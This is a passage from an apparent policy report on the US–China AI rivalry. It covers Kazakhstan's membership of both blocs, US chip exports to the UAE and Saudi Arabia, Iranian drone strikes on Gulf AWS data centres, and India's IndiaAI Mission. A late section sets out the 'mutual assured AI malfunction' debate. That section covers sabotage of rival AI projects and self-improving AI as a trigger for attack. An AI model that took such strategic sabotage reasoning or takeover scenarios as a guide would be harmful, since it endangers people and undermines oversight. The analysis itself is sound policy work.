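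Indonesia is another of these. Its coordinating minister for economic affairs signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai alongside Madiyev, but Indonesia has not joined Pax Silica. It is the world's largest producer of nickel, so it too has something to offer Washington. Its position may be more comfortable than Kazakhstan's, because Washington still has to persuade it to join and cannot threaten to expel it. Uzbekistan, also a WAICO founder, has been franker than either country. An aide to its president said in August that American companies had the most advanced chips and models, that Chinese open models were far cheaper, and that "we would like to have access to both", according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026).

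Some supporters of Pax Silica criticize the American position. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), political scientist Ian Bremmer calls the initiative good and overdue but doubts the wisdom of tying it to a choice between the superpowers. Many governments already worry about depending too much on the United States, and he asks why they should rely on President Trump's policies when these may not last. The short-lived order against the Claude models lends his argument some support.

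### Whether Kazakhstan can stay in both

Neither superpower is known to have punished Kazakhstan. Four days after the Reuters report, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for scientific research, and the two countries are also developing models for managing water. American business also continued, with Kazakhtelecom and Firebird's local company signing an initial agreement on 2 October to build a data centre. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026), an opinion article published in *The Astana Times* on 9 November, still treated the country as a partner of both.

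On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a further Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco, which proposes working groups on technology security and other subjects. Kazakhstan did not sign, but this does not appear to be a penalty for also joining the Chinese bloc. Finland, Greece, Norway, the Philippines and Sweden, all of which Kazakhstan had listed as Pax Silica members in June, did not sign either. If the ten signatories begin to decide who gets advanced technology, being outside the group will hurt Kazakhstan more than it does now.

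Washington could do the most damage by withholding chips. Kazakhstan's first supercomputer was late because the government had to wait for an American export licence, and Ekibastuz will need many more chips. Refusing or delaying licences would leave the existing supercomputers running but could stop the new site from growing. Google, which has agreed to run a cloud node in Astana, could also withdraw its services. The Meta weights behind the Kazakh-language models are safer, because Kazakhstan has already downloaded them.

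China could cut investment and joint research, or stop supplying its newest models. In August Beijing was already considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to Reuters. Such limits might hurt Kazakhstan even if it did everything China wanted. But Beijing has less reason than Washington to punish Kazakhstan for joining both blocs, because it advertises WAICO as open to all, and punishing a founding member for this would undermine that claim.

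Kazakhstan supplies more than a quarter of the uranium delivered to American power companies, which could not quickly replace it. This gives Kazakhstan some protection, but it may not extend to AI. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, was asked in January about countries close to China, including Kazakhstan. He replied that minerals and chipmaking raise "different levels of sensitivity". On that basis, Washington could keep buying Kazakhstan's minerals while restricting its access to chips. This would be a poor outcome for Kazakhstan, whose government joined Pax Silica hoping to make the country more than a supplier of raw materials.

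Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging", but that her country is in a "very precarious spot". Kazakhstan will find it harder to stay in both groups as the Ekibastuz project grows, because each new stage needs more American chips and gives Washington another chance to set conditions. Outsiders may struggle to tell when Washington is doing so. The licence delay for the first supercomputer came in 2024, before either group existed, so another delay would not by itself prove that Washington was punishing Kazakhstan for joining WAICO.

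## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia side with Washington for chips

The two largest Gulf economies, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), had chosen the American bloc by the time Kazakhstan joined both blocs. They want to build some of the world's biggest AI data centres, and they have accepted American conditions to get Nvidia chips for them. "We are not hedging," the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, says in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The UAE signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026 and has not joined WAICO.

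Both governments work mainly through companies they own or control. G42 builds and runs data centres in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. MGX invests Abu Dhabi's money in AI around the world. Humain, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025, is Saudi Arabia's closest equivalent to G42.

### The framework of May 2025

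Just before President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system that restricted many countries' access to advanced chips. On 15 May, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of data centres, more than four times the power of Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana. G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centres, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

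The published agreement behind the campus, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is brief. Washington promised to help launch the first gigawatt, subject to US security standards, and both governments promised to make Emirati investment in the United States easier. The text doesn't specify a number of chips, and the figure that most accounts repeat, 500,000 a year, comes from unnamed sources. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025) described a draft that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025, perhaps until 2030, with a fifth of them for G42. Bloomberg's account, carried by Fortune (2025), gave the same annual figure but an end date of 2027. The figure is a fair guide to what the UAE hoped for, but no public document obliges Washington to allow that many.

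The first phase of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. G42's partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). The later phases will probably be spread around the country, because Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres made a single site look unwise. Power is another constraint, since at full size the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

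### Licences for 35,000 chips each

After the Diffusion Rule ended, older rules still required a licence for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. In the autumn of 2025 the Commerce Department licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports to the UAE, but only after the Emiratis had committed to invest a "reciprocal" amount in the United States, according to TechInformed. On 19 November the department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which are part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

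Reuters, in a report carried by Business Recorder, valued each batch at about $1 billion. A gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 such chips, according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. Each licence therefore covered about 7 percent of the chips needed for a site the size of Stargate UAE. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year.

On the day of the approval, Humain announced that it planned to buy 600,000 chips, over three years according to a company press release. By February 2026, it expected to need 400,000 over four years, or half as many a year, according to Semafor. It had permission to buy less than half of either total.

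Commerce made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. The Middle East Institute urged it to, arguing that companies needed to know the standard before they invested and that other countries could copy it once it was public.

### The rule of July 2026

The US Commerce Department sorts countries into lettered groups that help determine which exports need a licence. Group D is for countries that raise particular concerns. The UAE was in D:3, for chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, for missile technology. On 10 July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a rule published in the Federal Register, moved the country from both groups to A:5, which includes close allies such as Britain and Australia.

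The missile category mattered for AI because Commerce requires a licence for the most advanced chips only in certain country groups, including D:4. A company in most A:5 countries can buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, unless it or its parent company is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Commerce instead kept the licence requirement for the UAE but exempted buyers on a new list. A sale is exempt only if the final recipient and every end user are on that list.

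Some of those buyers can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception that covers certain military, space and dual-use goods. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that exporters who use it must still meet certification, notification and record-keeping conditions.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
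| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| MGX | No, but Commerce intends to favour its licence applications | No |
| Other companies | No, but they can apply | No, but they can apply |

G42 can now order as many chips as Nvidia will sell it, while an Emirati start-up that is not on the list still needs a licence. A company that wants to join the list applies to Commerce. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments have no guaranteed say.

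Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. That is right about those buyers for now, but Washington can still stop a sale. The June order against the Claude models applied to A:5 countries too, so the UAE's new status would not have protected it. Approval under the July rule also leaves in place the separate controls on dangerous uses and users, which Commerce could use to require a licence for a particular Nvidia shipment to G42.

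### The security conditions that lapsed

Commerce had attached its security conditions to the export licences. Buyers on the list no longer need licences, so G42 can buy new chips without those conditions, as Just Security points out. Morgan Lewis describes the conditions in general terms as requirements for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion. The licences had also limited remote use of the data centres from China.

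Under general rules that still apply, an exporter needs a licence to supply chips in the UAE to a company headquartered in China, according to the law firm Covington. It also needs one if it knows that the chips will train a model for a Chinese company to use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. These rules depend heavily on what the exporter knows, whereas licence conditions could require the buyer to report what it was doing.

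G42 has offered a partial substitute called the Common Operating Picture. According to the UAE Embassy, the system uses cryptography to track the work done on G42's American chips and lets US partners check in real time who is using them. Helberg, the official in charge of Pax Silica, has praised it as a voluntary framework. G42's agreement with Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, also sets binding standards on cybersecurity and export controls. Core42 says the UAE's higher export status will make AI more secure, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026).

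A working version of the tracking system would be useful beyond the Gulf, since a safety agreement between the United States and China would need ways to check what data centres are doing. But G42 is still piloting it, and the public descriptions come from officials who favour the partnership. Participation is voluntary, so G42 could stop providing the information when American officials most wanted it.

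### What each side gave

According to The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. It also promised to match investment in its own AI infrastructure with investment in America's, a commitment it reaffirmed in July. The embassy puts the total Emirati investment pledge at $1.4 trillion, more than twice the country's annual economic output, so the pledge is best read as an ambition.

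The UAE backed the United States in its war against Iran in 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) lists support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign, among the reasons for the upgrade. The same rule lifted restrictions on American help for the UAE's drone programmes. By then Iran was firing missiles at the UAE, so the country already faced Snyder's second danger for allies, being dragged into a partner's quarrels.

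Emirati officials have also reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners. In July, G42 was considering selling shares to US investors, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). If G42 and Core42 have not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase, which leaves Commerce free to decide how much of G42 the Emiratis must sell.

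American ownership would make G42's chip supply more secure but weaken the UAE's claim to sovereign AI. G42, the country's main AI company, would answer to American shareholders, and the US government would have more authority over it. The UAE would still host the data centres, but it could be less sure of controlling them in a dispute with Washington.

Saudi Arabia made similar promises but got less in return. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, assured American officials that the company would not buy equipment from Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Humain has also invested in American companies and plans a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. But the July rule covered only the UAE. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment, and Morgan Lewis thinks that if they get it, their rules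 will be modelled on the UAE's.

The United States gained investment, customers for its chips and a wartime partner. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that it also gained a base from which American cloud companies can serve Asia and Africa before Chinese ones do. Just Security argues that Washington gave up control over a scarce resource without obtaining new security commitments or any visible concession on the UAE's relations with China and Russia. Both arguments have some force. The UAE had made its main promises in 2025, so the July upgrade mostly rewarded what it had already done or pledged. Washington now has less to offer in exchange for anything more, and its most obvious remaining leverage is G42's April deadline.

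### Emirati money in the Trump family's firm

Days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm that Trump's sons helped found. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the purchase a year later. The Trump family received about $187 million from the deal, according to press reports cited in a letter from Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office (2026). The firm's other founders include the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy.

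In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about the half-billion-dollar investment and the July rule. Citing press reports, she wrote that Sheikh Tahnoon had sought AI chips in meetings with US officials after he invested, and that the administration had overruled Commerce staff who warned that the technology might reach China. She added that the UAE is the only A:5 country that belongs to none of the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate export controls on sensitive goods.

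World Liberty confirmed the investment but denied that Trump or Witkoff was involved, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. A spokesperson called any link with the chip decisions "100% false", and the White House said the president's assets were in a trust managed by his children, according to Fortune (2026). White House counsel David Warrington said that Trump "has no involvement in business deals that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Kessler, whose bureau wrote the rule, testified in July that he had not discussed the UAE's export status with the firm or the family. In November Trump was still defending his decision to keep a stake in World Liberty, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026).

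The timing fits the accusation but does not prove it. After the purchase, G42 waited ten months for its licence and then got about a third of the chips it had wanted for a single year. If the money had bought the decision, G42 would probably have got more chips sooner. The much larger concession came after the UAE had supported an American war, which gave the administration another motive. But a president whose family has received money from a foreign official has a conflict of interest whether or not the money changes his decisions. Representatives Kamlager-Dove and Meeks have asked Commerce for its internal records of the decision, which would be better evidence than the timing.

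### Where the Gulf keeps other options

Despite the ambassador's words, some Emirati money goes to alternatives to the American companies. MGX has increased its investment in a data centre campus near Paris built around Mistral, the leading French developer, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing firm. Just Security interprets both moves as a way to keep options outside the two dominant ecosystems. France could give the UAE another source of models if Washington cut off American ones, but the chips would still be American, because Nvidia is a partner in the Mistral campus.

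It is unclear how much remains of the UAE's AI ties with China. G42 has reportedly had links to Huawei. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Warren cites, American intelligence intercepted communications suggesting that China hoped to use its relationship with G42 to obtain US technology. Those communications do not establish that G42 cooperated. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks object that Commerce has published no evidence that the UAE has fully ended its AI cooperation with China. The UAE's promise covers only AI, and the country has kept its wider relations with both China and Russia. In January 2024 it joined BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes both.

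The third option is to build models at home, and both countries had done so before the American deals. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has published its Falcon models since 2023. It trained the largest, the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B, on 3.5 trillion tokens. That took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The total is about 4 percent of the threshold in California's frontier AI law. The institute then turned to smaller models.

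In September 2025, four months after the deal with Trump, Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. It is one of the UAE's best-known models, and its first version was built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In Saudi Arabia, Humain's chatbot runs on ALLaM, the country's main Arabic model. Humain has also agreed to develop an Arabic model with the Californian video company Luma AI.

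In 2026 the Gulf's models lagged behind the best open-weight models, which were Chinese and themselves lagged behind the closed ones. The Gulf's models are still useful as a backup, because both governments could keep running them for Arabic speakers and routine official work if American companies withdrew. Even before the war, the Saudi government had begun to prioritise applications over training new models. G42 remains interested in open models and has joined an alliance that Nvidia started to promote secure ones. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential", according to *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026).

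### Whether the Gulf is a third centre of AI

Gulf officials hoped that the 2025 deals would make the region the world's third centre of AI, after the United States and China. The chips delivered so far fall short of that. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and by July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size. If each chip does the work of two or three of Nvidia's older H100s, even G42's full 35,000 would give it only 10 to 15 percent of the computing power at Amazon's Indiana site. American companies have more chips in the UAE under their own licences, but those companies decide how to use them.

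The data centres are also progressing more slowly than the more optimistic accounts suggest. The embassy advertises 500 megawatts coming online at the campus in 2026, whereas Reuters gives 200. In late October even the 200 megawatts were still only expected by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Even so, before the war the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the United States, according to a model cited by Just Security.

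Staff may be harder to get than chips. One workforce report estimates that about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia, nearly 70 percent in the United States and over 90 percent in Israel. Foreign training is not a handicap in itself, and a rich country can recruit quickly, but people who came for a salary can leave when the country comes under missile attack. G42 already has fewer skilled people than the big American cloud companies.

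Many of the known customers have financial ties to the region. Luma AI planned to run its video models on Saudi chips, and Humain had led the $900 million funding round that valued Luma at over $4 billion. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services in November 2026. It adds that funds from the region were reportedly discussing a share in OpenAI's next financing round, worth $20 billion to $30 billion. These companies have real uses for the computing power, but their business is weak evidence that companies without Gulf investment will become customers. G42's deal with the Spanish bank Santander is only an agreement to evaluate and develop joint projects, according to Zawya's *G42, Banco Santander Sign MoU to explore strategic cooperation in artificial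 intelligence*.

The Gulf is much closer to the top as an investor. Abu Dhabi's MGX has raised $49 billion for an AI fund and is aiming for over $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. The biggest American technology companies spend far more, but few other investors can offer as much. Investments abroad can bring profits and some influence over developers, but they don't add computing power at home.

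Humain is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and plans more than six gigawatts of capacity, which it says is on schedule, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). If Saudi Arabia and the UAE finish everything they have announced, they will together have about 11 gigawatts. That is close to the European Union's total data centre capacity at the end of 2025, and few people consider the EU a third centre of AI. The Gulf's capacity would be newer and built for AI, so it could matter more than this comparison suggests. But American companies would operate much of it, and the two countries would need Washington's consent for every new generation of chips.

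## Iran strikes data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before, and Iran was responding by firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. The Uptime Institute, which rates data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran attacked Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in April and July. More than eight months after the first strikes, Amazon had not fully restored its services in either country.

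### What Iran hit and what Amazon has repaired

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has three groups of data centres, called availability zones, in both the UAE and Bahrain. Customers who spread their work across the zones can normally lose one without interruption. The first strikes disabled two zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. They damaged buildings and cut off power, and firefighting caused water damage. Banking, payment, ride-sharing and food delivery services failed, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. AWS confirmed that drones were the cause nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, according to The Stack.

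Amazon's Bahrain operation ran on its two remaining zones for about a month. In early April the *Financial Times* reported a new Iranian attack on the Bahrain operation, according to DigiBangla Tech's *AWS Infrastructure Hit* (2026). A day earlier the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that runs Iran's missile programme, had threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. AWS lost a second zone that month, and all its services in Bahrain went down. At the end of April Amazon expected repairs in both countries to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

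The IRGC also released a video threatening G42's Stargate UAE cluster in Abu Dhabi. Satellite images suggest that construction continued despite the fighting, according to Just Security.

Iran resumed its attacks in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded strikes on a data centre in Askar on 18 and 21 July and on another in Zallaq on 24 July, according to ICT Business. The IRGC said that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain. Bloomberg found damage at both sites in European satellite images, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, but the images were too coarse to show whether the IRGC had exaggerated. BTW Media points out that Amazon's Bahrain services were already down, so the July attacks caused no new outage. The attacks may still have ruined equipment that Amazon hoped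 to repair.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing damaged equipment. A copy of its status page in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* still showed a major outage in both countries in mid-November, with the next update on Bahrain due in early 2027. By mid-November Bahrain had been without the service for about seven months. The UAE operation had been unreliable for more than eight, although some customers' systems kept working throughout. Most customers had moved to Amazon data centres in other countries, by copying their data in time or by restoring backups.

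### Why Iran attacked Amazon

Iran's IRGC said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. It called the July attack retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). Just Security interprets Iran's attacks on the Gulf monarchies as an attempt to push the United States towards a ceasefire. Data centres suited that purpose because they were American property on the territory of American partners, and because people across the Gulf noticed when their banking apps stopped working.

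AI may have influenced the choice of target. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, and has not disclosed whether the strikes affected it. The IRGC also said that the data centres it hit supported "the enemy's" military and intelligence work, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Amazon’s Bahrain Data Centers Hit by Recent Iranian Military Strikes*. Iran may therefore have wanted to disrupt the US military's software, but nothing in its explanations suggests that it was trying to slow the development of better models.

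The attacks did little to slow AI development. Amazon began operating in Bahrain in 2019 and in the UAE in 2022, and the known disruption was to everyday online services. According to Haranas, the company has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure. Its largest known AI training site is in Indiana.

### What the war adds to the cost of building in the UAE

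The strikes probably matter more for future data centres than for existing ones. Just Security estimates that the war would delay construction of a new data centre in the UAE by six months, raise the cost of building everything except the computing equipment by 10 percent because of shipping disruption, and add war insurance costing 0.5 percent of the capital investment each year. Together these are likely to push the returns below those of a data centre in the United States.

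The delay reverses the UAE's main advantage, its speed of construction. Before the war, a data centre took 22 months to build there, compared with about 24 in the United States. Six more months bring the UAE's total to 28, about four months longer than in the United States.

Stargate UAE has a budget of $30 billion, so insurance at 0.5 percent would cost $150 million a year. If buildings, power and cooling account for a third of the budget, a 10 percent increase in their cost would add $1 billion. The delay could cost even more. If the other $20 billion buys chips that stay competitive for five years, and they arrive on time but sit in a warehouse for six months, they lose a tenth of their useful life, worth about $2 billion. A developer that can postpone its chip orders would lose much less.

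Just Security calls its assumptions relatively conservative, and the insurance figure does look low. A premium of 0.5 percent a year would cover the total loss of a site only once every 200 years. Amazon lost its entire Bahrain service within about two months of the start of the war. The estimate also leaves out the cost of protecting buildings against drones and persuading engineers to work within range of them. But it compares commercial returns, and Abu Dhabi's state-backed companies may accept a lower return to have the computing power at home.

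By September 2026 OpenAI had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus, where it was expected to take a fifth of the capacity, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war may be one reason, but the chips for the campus were also late. The same report says the UAE is considering putting data centres underground, which would protect them better but raise construction costs much further.

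### What an excluded power can reach

Iran showed that a country far from the AI frontier can disable a modern data centre for months with drones. Data centres are large, cannot move and fail without power or cooling. In Bahrain, a drone that landed near a data centre was enough to disable a zone.

Most of the computing power behind frontier models, however, is in the United States, out of range of Iranian drones. A missile attack on American or Chinese territory would also start a war that almost any country outside the race would lose. Iran was already being bombed, so it had less to fear from retaliation than India or the European Union would. Cyberattacks have a longer range and are easier to deny, and Russia has plenty of experience with them.

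An attacker that reached a major site could seriously delay an AI developer's work. AI developers save copies of a model during training, so they could resume the work elsewhere, as Amazon's customers did with their bank software. But a frontier developer would need to find hundreds of thousands of spare chips when every large company is short of them. The best open-weight models are only months behind, so a developer could easily lose its lead if it lost its main training site for as long as Amazon's customers lost their data centres in the Gulf.

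For now, a country in Iran's position can mainly make it more expensive to build AI infrastructure in its own region. This does little to reduce the world's computing power, but it gives companies a reason to build in the United States instead, which leaves other countries more dependent on American data centres.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the superpowers already have reason to fear attacks on their AI projects, and that this fear could keep the peace. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale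 AI.

They suggest that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, a comparison that Amadori and colleagues cite as an example of the dominance doctrine. If the country lost control of its system, its rivals would also be in danger. They argue that rivals therefore have a motive to stop the project in either case. Rivals can spy on it, secretly corrupt a training run, openly attack its power supply or cooling with malware, or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A government that expects this has little to gain from a bid for dominance, so it should hold back.

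In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, object to the comparison between MAIM and nuclear mutual assured destruction. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a government to strike first, in peacetime, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone, and a nuclear-armed victim might well strike back. *Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of this danger and recommends that governments develop cyberattacks so that they need not resort to bombs, build large data centres far from cities, and make clear to each other in advance how a confrontation would escalate.

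It is also unclear which AI project would justify an attack. Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that governments can watch for a more specific danger, AI systems that take over AI research and improve themselves with little human help. This is a clearer threshold, but AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so governments would still have to agree on how large a share would justify an attack.

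In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could see a rival cross any such line. They might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, since counting chips would not necessarily reveal a breakthrough in software. Supporters of MAIM answer that frontier projects involve huge data centres and many employees, and that AI companies have weak defences against foreign spies. That answer is reasonable for American and Chinese intelligence agencies, but most other governments know far less about what happens inside a frontier developer.

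### When a third country can strike

MAIM can only work if restraint brings some safety. If Washington and Beijing each believed the other would leave a modest AI project alone, both would have a reason to keep their projects modest. But Iran attacked ordinary cloud data centres because of a war that wasn't about AI, and no understanding between the superpowers would have prevented it. Developers who fear such attacks will want to bury or disperse their data centres, whatever they use them for. These defences would also make a dangerous project harder for a superpower to sabotage and for inspectors or satellites to monitor.

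The threat is also less "mutual" for an excluded power, because a country without a frontier project has none for others to sabotage in return. The superpowers would have to deter it with sanctions, bombing or something else. They can do that to most countries, but it works less well against a government already at war with one of them, or one that believes a rival's superintelligence would end its independence anyway.

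Such a government might also mistake a commercial data centre for a threatening one, because a data centre that trains a frontier model looks much like one that runs chatbots for customers. Tehran could see the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi as part of an American bid for dominance even if companies used it only for chatbots. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises governments to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI. To prevent such mistakes, the superpowers would have to convince third countries of that distinction too.

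The most dangerous mistake would be for one superpower to blame the other for a third country's attack. This was unlikely in the Gulf, because drones and missiles leave wreckage and the IRGC claimed responsibility. Secret cyberattacks are much harder to trace. If someone corrupted an American training run during a crisis, engineers might take weeks to rule out an ordinary fault, and officials would probably suspect China first. A country that wanted both superpowers to fall behind might even hope they would blame each other. Cold War strategists called the nuclear version of this danger "catalytic war", a war between two powers provoked by a third.

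MAIM's supporters prefer cyberattacks to bombing because cyberattacks are less likely to start a war. That advantage shrinks once third countries can also carry them out, since the most covert sabotage is also the easiest to blame on the wrong government. More potential attackers could still discourage a superpower from openly seeking dominance, because it would have to defend its data centres against all of them. But more potential attackers would also make a crisis harder to control, and two governments that had agreed to limit their AI projects would need a way to establish who was behind an attack before responding.

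## India signs an American pact and builds its own models

India signed the Pax Silica declaration on 20 February 2026, along with a separate statement on AI with the United States. It was already spending Rs 10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion) on the IndiaAI Mission, a programme that supplies cheap computing power and pays for Indian models. Like the Gulf states, India has sided with Washington on chips, but it has worked harder than they have to develop models it could keep using if American companies withdrew.

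### The signing and the summit

India signed the Pax Silica declaration at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, presented the pact as a choice of free societies over "surveillance states", according to Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*. In the same speech, he praised India's determination "to chart your own course". India had a practical reason to improve its standing in Washington, because the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put it in the second tier of countries for access to advanced chips, but Pax Silica gave it no right to buy them. India has not joined the Chinese-led WAICO.

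The summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including China and the United States, which had refused to sign the previous summit's declaration in Paris. The New Delhi text was easier to sign because it requires little. Its safety provisions are voluntary measures by industry and a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. It sets no limits on models, does not require anyone to test them, and contains no promise that anyone could verify. It also lacks the Bletchley declaration's warning that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. Still, India showed that it could get both superpowers to endorse the same text, which might help if they ever wanted a go-between.

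### How the Mission supplies chips

The government rents most of the Mission's chips. Cloud companies bid to supply each type, and the lowest bid sets the price. Start-ups, universities and public bodies then apply for time on the chips at a discount. According to Pratyush Kumar, co-founder of the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI, start-ups developing models get 40 percent off, and the government pays the cloud company the difference.

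After three rounds of bidding, the average price was about Rs 115 per chip per hour, and about Rs 140 for an Nvidia H100, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Users pay about Rs 65 (roughly 70 cents) on average.

The pool contains about 38,000 chips, which some 15 companies share. It includes 12,896 H100s from the first round, as well as chips from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. Even if every chip were as powerful as an H100, the pool would have only about 5 percent of the computing power of Amazon's site in Indiana.

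An official told Business Standard in October that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government therefore plans to let the cloud companies sell time on these AI chips to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. In the next round, for 10,000 more chips, it will buy five years of computing time in advance and distribute it to applicants, which guarantees the suppliers an income.

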